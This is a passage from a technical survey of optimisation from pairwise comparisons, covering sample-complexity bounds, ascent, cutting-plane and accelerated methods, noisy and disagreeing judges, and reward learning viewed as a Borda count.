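Near x, f_θ is almost linear with gradient θ, so estimating the comparison gradient means estimating θ. Far from x, the denominator brings utility back towards zero for every θ, so distant points provide little information about θ. Nearby points also differ only slightly in utility, so every comparison has a small gap.

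The next step limits how much one answer can reveal, as measured by Fisher information, which describes how strongly the probabilities of the answers depend on θ. Each answer carries at most 22γ²ρ² of Fisher information, summed over all coordinates, so T answers carry at most I = 22γ²ρ²T. If this total is split equally among the d coordinates, each has I/d, which leaves a squared error of about d/I per coordinate and d²/I for the whole vector. The van Trees inequality makes this rigorous for any estimator.

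It remains to choose ρ. A small ρ makes the objectives harder to tell apart but also more curved, so L limits how small it can be. With the smallest ρ that L allows, of order ε/(γL), the number of answers must be at least of order

γ²L²d²/ε⁴.

If the curvature can change only at a bounded rate M, the smallest allowed ρ is of order √(ε/(γM)), and the lower bound is of order γMd²/ε³. The bounds apply when ε is small enough. They scale with d and ε in the same way as the estimator's guarantee, but the constants differ greatly. In the first case, the guarantee is about 8,400 times the lower bound, so the theory doesn't determine how many answers a particular problem needs.

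When answers are exact, the ratio search needs about 3.3 more comparisons per dimension for each extra decimal digit of accuracy in the direction. For a smooth judge, each extra digit multiplies the number of comparisons by 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the curvature.

### What the frequencies reveal about steepness

An advantage of a smooth judge over exact answers is that the learner can tell how much steeper the objective is at one point than at another. Because γ is the same everywhere, the lengths of G at two points have the same ratio as the lengths of ∇f.

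An exact judge gives the same answers whether its utility is z or exp(z), but a noisy judge's choice frequencies differ between the two. With γ = 1/4 and h = 0.1, a Bradley–Terry judge with utility z prefers the higher option 52.5 percent of the time at every z. With utility exp(z), it prefers the higher option 52.6 percent of the time at z = 0 and 68.5 percent at z = 2. The learner can also distinguish z from z³ at the origin, where z³ has slope zero and the judge prefers the higher option only 50.025 percent of the time.

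Adding up the comparison gradient along a path between two points gives γ times their difference in utility. Noisy answers therefore determine f up to a constant factor and an additive constant, whereas exact answers determine it only up to an increasing transformation. This extra information matters when the learner wants to average over judges with different preferences, which a later section covers.

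The constant factor stays out of reach. Take one judge with utility f and link 1/2 + Φ(t), and another with utility 2f and link 1/2 + Φ(t/2). The second judge cares twice as much about every difference but is half as decisive per unit of utility. For any pair, the second judge's probability of preferring y is

1/2 + Φ((2f(y) − 2f(x))/2) = 1/2 + Φ(f(y) − f(x)),

the same as the first judge's. Their comparison gradients are equal, but their true gradients differ by a factor of two. No number of answers can separate the two judges. As Chen and colleagues show, any estimate of the true gradient therefore has a mean squared error of at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/4 for one of them. The preferred direction is unaffected, because G and ∇f point the same way.

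A learner who knows the link function from some other source can recover actual differences in utility. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, give a simple way to do this for a Bradley–Terry judge. The learner repeats one comparison until the answer changes. If the first k answers were the same, the estimated difference for γ = 1/4 is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

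with a plus sign if those answers favoured y and a minus sign if they favoured x. Three wins for y followed by a loss give 1.83, for example. A single estimate is very noisy, but its expected value is exactly f(y) − f(x). For two equally good options, the routine takes three comparisons on average.

Chayti and colleagues also find that probes work best at an intermediate distance. They weigh the number of comparisons against the spread of the estimates, relative to the largest difference in utility among the pairs. For γ = 1/4, the best value for this difference is about 1.5, at which the better option wins 82 percent of the time. Noise dominates when the difference is much smaller. If it is much larger, the judge repeats the same answer many times before changing it, and the expected number of comparisons grows exponentially with the difference.

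This saturation also limits what a learner can guarantee without knowing the link. On a line, slopes of 1,000 and 10,000 both produce nearly unanimous answers unless the probe is extremely short. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of comparisons, some linear objective makes the error in the comparison gradient arbitrarily large. They again argue by counting, since T answers can lead to at most 2^T different estimates, while the possible slopes have no upper limit. Any guarantee must therefore assume an upper bound on the gradient's length, whereas finding a direction from exact answers requires a minimum slope.

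## From estimated directions to a good solution

A learner who can see the gradient can take the natural step ∇f(x)/L, which gets shorter as the slope levels off near a maximum. Exact comparisons reveal the direction of this step but not its length, so a learner who has only comparisons needs another way to decide how far to move.

Except in the part on non-concave objectives, f is concave and smooth with constant L, and the search starts at most a distance R from a best point x*. The difficulty of reaching an optimality gap η then depends on the dimension d and a single ratio,

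A = LR²/η.

Because f is smooth, the starting gap is at most LR²/2. When A = 10,000, the learner must therefore shrink the largest possible starting gap by a factor of 5,000. Doubling f doubles both L and η, so A does not change.

### Steps of a chosen length

Normalised gradient ascent moves a distance s along the preferred direction n. This changes the squared distance to x* by

s² − 2s⟨n, x* − x⟩,

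so the learner gets closer to x* whenever s is less than 2⟨n, x* − x⟩. An argument from Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Dueling Convex Optimization*, shows that this inner product cannot be small while the gap is still large. By smoothness, every point within r = √(2η/L) of x* has a gap of at most η. If the gap at x is larger than η, all these points are better than x, including x* − rn. Better points lie on the uphill side of the tangent plane at x, so ⟨n, x* − rn − x⟩ is at least zero, which means that ⟨n, x* − x⟩ is at least r.

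With s = r, each step therefore reduces the squared distance by at least r² = 2η/L. The squared distance starts at R² or less and cannot become negative, so the learner reaches a gap of η within A/2 steps. For A = 10,000, that is at most 5,000 steps, each with a length of about 1.4 percent of R.

The argument uses concavity only to show that the better points lie on one side of a plane. This is also true for quasi-concave objectives, because their better points form a convex set. Gasnikov and colleagues prove convergence for smooth, strictly quasi-concave objectives. Scheinberg and Xiong don't use an objective function, and instead measure progress by the distance between the best options and the level set of the current point, which doesn't change when one relabels utilities.

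An error of ε in an estimated direction can reduce the inner product by up to εR, so the error must stay well below r/R = √(2/A), or 0.014 in the example. If it is half that, steps of length r/2 still succeed, but the bound on the number of steps rises from A/2 to 2A. Estimating directions also requires a minimum slope, which concavity guarantees. At any point within R of x* where the gap exceeds η, the gradient has length at least η/R, because otherwise the objective could not rise by η on the way to x*.

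A fixed step of length r requires the learner to know L. *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions* (Zhang and Li, 2024) instead uses steps of length R√(2/t) at iteration t, so the learner needs to know only R. Early steps can leave the ball of radius R, so the method moves any point outside the ball back to its edge. The paper's guarantee requires 64A steps.

With either rule, the last point may not be the best one, because a step of set length can overshoot the maximum. The learner therefore records the best point so far, which requires one extra comparison per step.

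### One comparison per step

In high dimension, estimating the preferred direction n accurately takes thousands of comparisons, but plain ascent doesn't need an accurate estimate. Saha and colleagues draw a random unit vector u, compare x + hu with x − hu, and move a short distance towards the winner. The parts of these moves perpendicular to n average out over many steps, as they do when the learner averages probes at a single point. On average, each step moves about 0.8/√d times as far along n as a step of the same length taken directly along n.

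If the probes are very short, repeating the calculation above with this factor gives a step length of about 0.8r/√d and an average of at most 0.79dA steps. Including the comparisons used to keep a record of the best point, the total is about 1.6dA comparisons, or 16 million for d = 1,000 and A = 10,000.

Accurate directions would require far more comparisons. If Tao and colleagues' fitted formula extends to 1,000 dimensions, estimating each direction with an error of 0.007 takes about 14,000 comparisons, and the 2A steps take 280 million in total. Saha and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee than the calculation here, about 970dA steps, partly because they use 1/20 as a lower bound for a factor that is actually about 0.8.

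The stochastic three points method, which El Houcine Bergou, Eduard Gorbunov and Peter Richtárik published in 2020, reaches the order dA without estimating directions. It compares x with a point on either side of it along a random line and keeps the best of the three. Zhang and Li acknowledge that this method had already achieved the rate that their ascent method reaches in a different way.

### Discarding half the region

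At any point x, the direction n also lets the learner discard everything on the downhill side of the plane through x perpendicular to n, because all better options lie on the uphill side. Cutting-plane methods repeat this at a central point of the remaining region.

Richtárik and Mahran analyse the version that cuts through the centre of gravity. They start with a ball of radius 2R. A classical theorem guarantees that every cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region removes at least 1/e of the volume, or 37 percent, and a cut through a symmetrical region removes half. Around x* there is a ball of radius √(η/L) whose points all have gaps of at most η/2. As long as no centre has reached the target, every cut leaves this ball intact. The region starts with (2√A)^d times the volume of the ball, so the cuts must end after about

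e·d·ln(2√A)

of them, which is 14,400 in the example.

The number of comparisons depends only logarithmically on the accuracy η, so cutting planes suit learners who want a very small gap. But the method needs about d cuts, and finding a direction for each takes about d comparisons, so the total is of order d², up to logarithmic factors. Karabag and colleagues' earlier method, which encloses the remaining region in an ellipsoid, needs order d⁴ comparisons.

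Computing the centre of gravity takes no comparisons, but it becomes impractical in high dimension. Zhang and Li obtain the order d² with a more recent cutting-plane method that avoids this computation.

### Why acceleration seemed to need the gradient's length

Ordinary gradient ascent needs on the order of A gradients. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found an accelerated method that needs only on the order of √A, by combining each gradient with information from earlier ones. For A = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of gradients from 10,000 to 100.

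Nesterov's steps are proportional to the gradient's length, which comparisons cannot reveal. Zhang and Li therefore left open in 2024 whether any comparison method could accelerate in this way.

Accelerated methods that use only comparisons already existed for objectives with a minimum curvature, but the standard way to extend such methods to any concave f does not work here. It gives f the required curvature by subtracting a small multiple of ‖x − x₀‖², where x₀ is the starting point. A learner who can only compare values of f cannot compare values of the modified function, because f and 2f produce the same answers but can rank the same two points differently after the subtraction.

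Richtárik and Mahran solved the problem in November 2026 with a method that uses only directions and searches. It keeps a memory vector m, which starts at zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the preferred direction n at the current point x and add it to m.
2. Search the line from x along n for its best point p.
3. Search the plane through x₀ that contains the directions p − x₀ and m. Its best point becomes the new x.

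With a line search, the learner doesn't need to know the step length. The ideal gradient step, of length ‖∇f(x)‖/L, ends somewhere on the search line, so the best point on that line is at least as good as the ideal step's endpoint.

### How the proof works

Suppose first that all directions and searches are exact. Let Δₖ be the optimality gap before iteration k, and let Gₖ and nₖ be the gradient's length and direction. The proof uses Gₖ, but the method does not.

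A gradient step on a smooth objective gains at least Gₖ²/(2L), and the line search does at least as well. Hence

Δₖ − Δₖ₊₁ ≥ Gₖ²/(2L).

The plane search makes each new direction perpendicular to m, the sum of the earlier ones. If x is the best point in a plane, the objective has no slope along that plane, so the gradient at x is perpendicular to both m and x − x₀. By Pythagoras, each iteration adds exactly 1 to the squared length of m, so the length of m is √K after K iterations. If all the directions were the same, it would be K.

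Concavity gives Δₖ ≤ Gₖ⟨nₖ, x* − x⟩, and because the gradient is perpendicular to x − x₀, one can replace x by x₀. Dividing by Gₖ and adding up the K iterations gives

Δ₀/G₀ + … + Δ_{K−1}/G_{K−1} ≤ ⟨m, x* − x₀⟩ ≤ R√K.

This limits how often the gradient can be short while the gap is large. Long gradients aren't a problem, because the line search then makes a lot of progress.

To combine the two facts, let tₖ = (Δₖ − Δₖ₊₁)/Δₖ². The first inequality implies that Δₖ/Gₖ is at least 1/√(2Ltₖ). Each tₖ is at most 1/Δₖ₊₁ − 1/Δₖ, so all of them together add up to at most 1/Δ_K. For a given total, the sum of the terms 1/√tₖ is smallest when the tₖ are equal, which makes it at least K^(3/2)·√Δ_K. Comparing this with R√K gives

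Δ_K ≤ 2LR²/K².

The exact method therefore reaches the target in √(2A) iterations, or 142 for A = 10,000. It belongs to a family that goes back to work by Arkadi Nemirovski in 1982. Other methods in the family add up gradients, sometimes with weights that grow over time, whereas Richtárik and Mahran add up unit vectors.

With comparisons, all three steps are approximate. The learner finds n by the ratio search, searches the line by bisection, and encloses the best point of the plane in shrinking ellipses. After each search, it keeps the old point if the new one is worse. The proof still holds if the errors are small enough, but the number of iterations rises to 10√A. Richtárik and Mahran developed the work in collaboration with AI. Around the same time, LongTails, an automated research system, produced a related method that searches three-dimensional boxes and has nearly the same bound.

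### What the methods cost

The table gives the orders of growth, up to logarithmic factors, and their values for d = 1,000 and A = 10,000. The last column includes the constants and logarithms. Its figure for ascent is an average, calculated for one random probe per step, while the figures for the other two methods are for the worst case and come from Richtárik and Mahran's formulas.

| Method | Order | Order in the example | With constants and logarithms |
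|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised ascent | dA | 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| Cutting planes | d² | 10⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| Accelerated method | d√A | 10⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| Lower bound for any method | d·min(d, √A) | 10⁵ | 12 |

Comparing growth rates alone, acceleration improves on plain ascent by a factor of 100 and on cutting planes by a factor of 10. It is better than cutting planes until A exceeds d², which is a million here. Above that threshold, cutting planes match the lower bound, so a learner who knows d and A can choose a method that is optimal up to logarithmic factors in either range.

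The last column ranks the methods differently. Each of the accelerated method's 1,000 iterations may use about 27,000 comparisons to estimate the direction and 171,000 for the plane search. The plane search needs the same number of comparisons in any dimension, so its share shrinks as d grows, but in 1,000 dimensions it raises the accelerated method's guaranteed limit above the simplest method's total. These are upper limits, and a well-designed program might use far fewer comparisons. If the exact method's 142 iterations were enough and the plane searches needed few comparisons, the total would be about 4 million. The result establishes how the number of comparisons grows, but it does not yet show that acceleration reduces that number for a problem of this size. The lower bound is also weak at this size, because its constant of 1/8,192 reduces 10⁵ to about 12.

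### What function values would add

A learner who sees exact function values can estimate a gradient from d + 1 of them and use it in Nesterov's method. This takes order d√A values, and Yuriy Dorn and colleagues showed in 2026 that no method can do better when A is between 32 and d². Two function values are enough to answer one comparison, so half this lower bound applies to comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran therefore come within a factor of order log d of what a learner could achieve with exact values.

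Besides this small loss in the number of queries, the comparison method has larger disadvantages. With function values, a learner can estimate the gradient's length and multiply it by the distance to x* to get an upper bound on the optimality gap. The comparison method has no such stopping test, so it runs for a number of iterations fixed in advance and needs L, R and η to set that number.

The searches also compare points of almost equal utility. For A = 10,000, the plane search must find a point whose utility is within about 5 × 10⁻³³ LR² of the best in its disc. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a direct implementation could return wrong answers. No human judge could distinguish utilities this close.

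### Ascent with unreliable judges

If every answer is right with probability at least p > 1/2, majority votes over repeated comparisons restore all these guarantees. Saha and colleagues obtain a bound of order dA/(p − 1/2)² for ascent, and Richtárik and Mahran reduce A to √A. The voting routines of Saha and colleagues and of Jamieson and colleagues can be run without knowing p.

Smooth judges require different methods. The earliest is dueling bandit gradient descent, which Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims proposed in 2009 for tuning search engines. It compares the current settings with a random nearby probe and, if the probe wins, moves a little towards it. A probe in an uphill direction wins slightly more often, so the average move follows the comparison gradient. The average move also gets shorter as the slope levels off, which would not happen with an exact judge.

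Yue and Joachims measured regret, the total shortfall of all the options shown to users, because a search engine must serve people while it learns. They defined shortfall in terms of the probability of losing to the best option, not in units of utility. Their bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) for T comparisons, so the bound on the average shortfall falls as T^(−1/4). Reducing that average bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. In 2017 Wataru Kumagai improved the regret bound to about √T under stricter assumptions, including a minimum curvature.

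Jamieson and colleagues (2012) instead studied the final optimality gap, for objectives whose curvature is at least μ. Their method repeatedly picks a random coordinate and uses comparisons to find the best point along it. A line search along coordinate i gains at least gᵢ²/(2L), where gᵢ is the slope along that coordinate. Averaged over the d coordinates, the gain is at least μ/(dL) times the current gap, so about (dL/μ)·ln(1/η) line searches are enough to reduce the gap from 1 to η.

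The number of comparisons in each search depends on the noise. Under Jamieson and colleagues' noise condition with exponent κ, given in the first section, telling apart two options that differ in utility by η can take about (1/η)^(2(κ−1)) answers. As η shrinks, the number of comparisons per search grows only logarithmically for bounded-error judges (κ = 1), but as 1/η² for Thurstone and Bradley–Terry judges (κ = 2). They prove that no method can improve on this power of η, although their upper and lower bounds differ in the power of d.

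With exact answers, this kind of coordinate search can work without a minimum curvature, although Saha and colleagues argue that it fails without one. Random Pursuit, a similar method that searches along random lines, needs order dA iterations for any smooth concave objective. The noisy line search does need curvature to avoid near-ties.

*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) allows link functions that are flat at zero. Suppose the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half roughly in proportion to the p-th power of a small difference. To get within η of the optimal value, the method then needs order 1/η^(4p) comparisons for smooth concave objectives, and order 1/η^(2p) if they also have a minimum curvature. A Bradley–Terry judge has p = 1. For a judge with p = 3, halving η multiplies the number of comparisons by 4,096 without a minimum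 curvature and by 64 with one.

### Objectives that change over time

In their 2021 paper, Saha and colleagues prove that comparisons can fail completely when the objective changes from one question to the next and the learner wants the option with the best average utility. Their example, translated to hearing aids, has two settings, x and y. In 99 percent of situations the listener is in a quiet room, where y is better by 0.01. In the other 1 percent the listener is in a noisy restaurant, where x is better by 1. On average, x is ahead by

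0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

If the advantage of x in the restaurant were only 0.1, y would be ahead by 0.0089. But in both cases exact answers favour y in 99 percent of comparisons, so the learner cannot determine which setting is better, however many answers it collects.

The result depends on answers that ignore the size of a difference. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, assume a smooth judge whose link slope γ is known and the same in every round. An adversary may choose a different concave objective for each round, as long as it fixes the whole sequence in advance. In each round the learner compares x + hu with x − hu for a random unit vector u, and forms the vector

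d/(4γh) · yu,

where y is +1 if x + hu wins and −1 otherwise. On average this is close to the current gradient, including its length. The learner can feed it to any standard algorithm that accepts gradients of changing objectives.

Short probes are essential even with a smooth judge. For a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1/4, x beats y in 49.98 percent of direct comparisons in the first version of the hearing-aid example and in 49.78 percent in the second. The learner can now tell the versions apart, but the majority still favours y in both. The link flattens for large differences, so the rare strong preference for x gets too little weight. Short probes compare nearby settings, where all differences are small and win rates depart from 50 percent almost in proportion to them.

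However, very short probes make the vector yu/h long and noisy. Over T rounds, the noise adds a term proportional to √T/h to the total shortfall, and showing people displaced options adds a term proportional to hT. The two terms balance when h is proportional to T^(−1/4), which gives a total of order T^(3/4). The table, which omits logarithmic factors, shows how Lu and colleagues improve on this for better-behaved objectives. The last column converts their bounds into the number of rounds needed to bring the average shortfall to at most η.

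| Objective in each round | Total shortfall | Rounds for an average of η |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | T^(3/4) | 1/η⁴ |
| Concave and smooth | T^(2/3) | 1/η³ |
| Minimum curvature | T^(2/3) | 1/η³ |
| Smooth, with minimum curvature | T^(1/2) | 1/η² |

These bounds compare the learner with the best single option in hindsight. Lu and colleagues also compare the learner with a moving target. This multiplies the first bound by a factor that grows with the square root of the distance the target moves.

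A fixed objective is a special case. For smooth concave objectives, Lu and colleagues improve the 1/η⁴ rate that Saha and colleagues obtained in 2022 to 1/η³, but they assume more about the link, including its slope at zero. If γ could vary from round to round, the impossibility result would apply again, because one cannot separate the size of a utility difference from the judge's decisiveness using the answers alone.

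### Objectives with several peaks

Without concavity, a learner can get stuck at a local maximum, and finding the global maximum is intractable in general. Theorems therefore guarantee only an approximate stationary point, where the gradient's length is at most some small β. Normalised ascent can reach such a point with rough estimates of the gradient's direction. Zhang and Li use steps of length β/(3L) and allow a direction error of up to 1/6, about ten degrees. While the gradient is longer than β, each step gains at least 0.27β²/L, so the number of steps is of order 1/β² and the number of comparisons is of order d/β², up to a logarithmic factor.

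*Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the power of β by learning how the objective curves. It assumes exact answers and a bound on how fast the curvature changes. The basic step estimates the preferred directions at x, x + ty and x − ty, for a unit vector y and a small distance t. Because t is small, the gradient at x is almost exactly the average of the gradients at the two outer points. This fixes the ratio of the outer gradients' lengths, because their parts perpendicular to the middle gradient must cancel. The learner can then work out the direction in which the gradient changes along y.

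Repeating this for d perpendicular vectors, and solving similar triangles to find the relative sizes of the changes, gives the whole matrix of second derivatives up to a constant factor. A further triangle gives its size relative to the gradient. The learner now knows the local shape of the objective up to scale, which is enough to find the best point of a quadratic approximation within a small ball. Each such move gains an amount of order β^(3/2), and the total is of order

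d²/β^(3/2)

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, this beats d/β² only when β is below 1/d². In 100 dimensions, the saving starts at a slope of 0.0001. Whether any method needs d² comparisons for this task is an open question.

Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the search visits a stationary point, because exact answers aren't enough to identify which visited point it is. They suggest returning the best point visited, which works for problems where the slope is small wherever the utility is nearly maximal. A stationary point may also be a saddle, which is a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. Zhang and Li give a method that escapes saddles and takes on the order of d^(3/2)/β^(5/2) comparisons.

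With a smooth judge, the learner can check whether a point is stationary, but the search takes many more comparisons. Chen and colleagues use their estimate of the comparison gradient in ordinary gradient ascent, which takes about 1/β² steps to reduce the gradient's length to β. Each estimate takes on the order of d²/β⁴ comparisons, or d²/β³ if the curvature changes at a bounded rate, so the whole search takes on the order of d²/β⁶ or d²/β⁵ comparisons, respectively. Halving β multiplies these totals by 64 and 32, compared with 4 for normalised ascent with exact answers.

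## When judges disagree or no single objective exists

A manufacturer that wants one factory setting for all its hearing aids has to ask many listeners, and they will disagree. Suppose each answer comes from a judge picked at random, and judges of type j make up a share pⱼ of the population and have utility fⱼ. A common target is the average utility,

f = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …,

whose preferred direction is that of the average gradient. Whether comparisons reveal this direction depends on how the judges make mistakes.

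### Two judges on a line

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using two equally common judges and a single setting z. In one population the judges' utilities are 3z and −z, so the average is z, which rises with z. In another they are z and −3z, so the average is −z, which falls as z increases. In both populations the first judge always prefers the larger z and the second always prefers the smaller, so exact answers are identical, even if the learner knows which judge gave each one. A learner who reports "rising" with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first population and q in the second, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Bounded-error answers don't help either, because an exact judge meets their condition.

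When judges disagree, the signed average of random probes converges, up to a positive factor, to p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …, the average of the judges' preferred directions. Each judge contributes a vector of length 1, however much they care. If half the listeners have gradient (10, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average gradient is (5, 0.5), about 6 degrees from pure bass, but with exact answers the signed average approaches a direction 45 degrees from pure bass.

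### Smooth answers and the average gradient

With smooth judges, a randomly chosen judge prefers y to x with probability

p₁(1/2 + Φ₁(f₁(y) − f₁(x))) + p₂(1/2 + Φ₂(f₂(y) − f₂(x))) + ….

The gradient of this probability at y = x is the comparison gradient of the whole population:

G(x) = p₁γ₁∇f₁(x) + p₂γ₂∇f₂(x) + ….

If every judge has the same link slope γ, this is γ times the average gradient. In the two-judge example, with Bradley–Terry judges (γ = 1/4) and h = 0.1, the higher option wins 52.5 percent of comparisons in the first population and 47.5 percent in the second, so the learner can now distinguish the two populations.

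The probe must be short, as in the earlier example of the quiet room and the restaurant. Suppose 40 percent of judges have utility 3z and 60 percent have −z. Their average utility is then 0.6z, so a higher z is better on average.

| Probe distance h | Judges who prefer the higher option |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.5% |
| 1 | 54.2% |
| 2 | 47.1% |
| 5 | 40.4% |

At long distances almost every judge answers with certainty, so the comparisons show how many judges prefer each option but not how strongly. A few judges with very steep utilities can make a shorter probe necessary for everyone, because one term in Chen and colleagues' bound on the bias is proportional to the average cube of the judges' gradient lengths.

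When judges disagree, opposing gradients cancel and shorten the average gradient, which makes the direction harder to estimate. Disagreement does not raise the bound on the estimator's variance, because each answer contributes a vector of the same length whichever judge gives it.

### When some judges are more decisive

If the link slopes differ, G(x) weights each judge by their decisiveness, γⱼ. For example, if half the judges have utility 3z and γ = 1/20, and the other half have utility −z and γ = 1/4, their contributions are 0.15 and −0.25. The estimate then points toward lower z, even though average utility increases with z.

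More answers cannot correct this, because only the product γⱼfⱼ affects a judge's choices. If, in both of the original populations, the judge who cares three times as much has a link slope of 1/12 and the other judge has 1/4, then every judge answers like a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1/4 and utility z or −z. The two populations again give identical answers, so those answers cannot determine the sign of the average slope. Smooth answers identify the sign only if we assume that all judges share the same link slope.

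Under that assumption, two judges care equally about a small change if it shifts their choice probabilities equally. This convention for comparing people is questionable when decisiveness depends on something other than how much a judge cares. Lapses of attention, for example, lower a judge's link slope, so inattentive people count for less. Unequal weights don't distort the direction if all judges share the same utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a separate decisiveness parameter for each annotator. It leaves open whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility or some robust compromise, and when comparisons can identify any of these.

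### Reward learning as a Borda count

In reward learning, chatbot developers often fit a single score per response to comparisons from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, these scores rank the options by a voting rule called Borda count. Here, an option's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other options. The proof assumes a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited answers, pairs chosen uniformly at random from a finite set, and no restriction on the scores.

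The best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from the effect of a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If each voter compares every pair, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score, although a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. The fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the voters prefer red to blue. Blue would have scored highest if green had been left out of the comparisons.

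Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three supporters of blue falsely ranked green above red, red's wins would fall from 7 to 4 and blue would come first.

The Borda count is closely related to the weighted gradient. For smooth judges and options close to x, the probability that a random judge prefers a to b is approximately

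1/2 + p₁γ₁(f₁(a) − f₁(b)) + p₂γ₂(f₂(a) − f₂(b)) + ….

Averaging over b leaves a constant plus p₁γ₁f₁(a) + p₂γ₂f₂(a) + …, so the Borda count ranks nearby options by average utility weighted by decisiveness. It departs from this weighted average when options are far apart or answers are exact. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count then averages an option's percentile in each judge's ranking, which limits the influence of strong feelings.

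They illustrate the effect with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a minority needs the information badly. Reward learning gives information about the grant a low score, although its average utility is high. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if each person's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. But in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from exact comparisons, as the example of two judges on a line suggests.

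Disagreement can be visible in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number. In their dataset, half the labels favoured the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, and the model's input did not include which criterion applied. The responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53 percent for the mixture. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary single-number score fitted to the mixture favoured the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

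### Later replies

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) adds that a Borda count can fail to select a compromise. In its example, the option with the highest total utility never comes first on any question, and it loses to one that often does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that the theorem describes a limiting case. Real datasets contain few comparisons per response, and the model has to generalise across prompts, so an actual reward model need not follow the Borda ranking.

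*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the bias in terms of directions. It assigns each person a utility that is linear in features of the options, with gradient β. If the differences between compared options follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of the β's. Each person's weight is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the probability that they choose the first option. People who answer nearly at random therefore get the most weight per unit of utility.

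This is consistent with weighting by decisiveness because the two results describe different distances. When compared options differ by about one unit in each feature, a person whose β has length 0.1 pulls the estimate with a force of 0.025, compared with 0.21 for length 1 and 0.39 for length 10. The pull grows almost in proportion to the length of β while choices are uncertain, then levels off near 0.4. Once it levels off, everyone contributes a vector of nearly the same length, as with exact judges. The paper's claim that the pull of the most confident people vanishes conflicts with its own formula, which gives the limit near 0.4.

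Aouad and colleagues propose choosing scores that agree with as many individual answers as possible, without regard to predicted probabilities. This works if disagreement is symmetric, so that any deviation from the average utility is as likely as its mirror image. On any pair, the deviations then favour each option equally often, and the majority chooses the option with the higher average utility. The population therefore answers like a single noisy judge with the average utility. For linear utilities, the error in the estimated direction shrinks as n^(−1/3) for n answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

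In a test that used simulated people modelled on real users and did not enforce symmetry, the new method reduced the angle between the estimate and the average direction from 63 to 41 degrees. Its ranking differed from the population average on 8 percent of pairs instead of 12. An error of 41 degrees is still large, and the symmetry assumption excludes the most concerning cases. In the paper's opening example, 70 percent of people mildly prefer one option and 30 percent strongly prefer the other. The standard fit ranks the majority's option higher, and the new estimator would too.

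### Optimisation without a utility function

Scheinberg and Xiong avoid the question of which utility to maximise by taking the preferences themselves as the starting point, an approach they call function-free optimisation. They make these assumptions:

- The preferences are complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z).
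- Ties with x occur only on the boundary of the set of options at least as good as x, so there are no thick regions of indifference.
- That set is convex.
- At every option that is not optimal, the level set is smooth enough for two balls of some radius r > 0 to touch it from opposite sides.

The level-set gap measures progress as the distance from the best options to the level set through x, which contains every option exactly as good as x. Suppose a listener's ideal setting is (0, 0) and two settings (b, t) are equally good when they have the same value of b² + 100t². The level set through (10, 0) is an ellipse that passes through (0, 1), so the gap is 1 decibel even though (10, 0) is 10 decibels from the ideal. A small gap therefore means that x is as good as some option near the best, but x itself may be far away.

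The method is normalised ascent, with directions from the search for perpendicular tangent directions. As before, the proof needs a lower bound on ⟨n, x* − x⟩. Start at a best option x* and move a distance t against the preferred direction n at x, until reaching the level set through x. This point, x* − tn, is as good as x, so it cannot lie on the downhill side of the tangent plane at x. Hence

⟨n, x* − x⟩ ≥ t ≥ level-set gap.

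By the earlier calculation for normalised ascent, a learner who starts at distance D and takes steps of length ε along exact directions therefore reaches a gap of ε within D²/ε² steps. Each direction costs about d comparisons, so the total is of order

dD²/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. Neither the smoothness constant L nor the values of any utility enter this count.

Estimated directions need one more condition, because the radius r may shrink so much near the best options that any fixed probe becomes too long. Scheinberg and Xiong require r to be at least a fixed fraction of the gap, or else at least some fixed positive length. Preferences that a concave quadratic utility can represent satisfy this condition, with a fraction equal to the square root of the ratio of smallest to largest curvature. In the ellipse example the fraction is 1/10, and the radius at (10, 0) is indeed 0.1. With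 this fraction and 100 dimensions, reducing the gap to a tenth of the starting distance takes at most 600 directions and 1.6 million comparisons. A second version of the method adjusts its steps and probes as it runs and does not require D or the fraction in advance, but its bound has more logarithmic factors.

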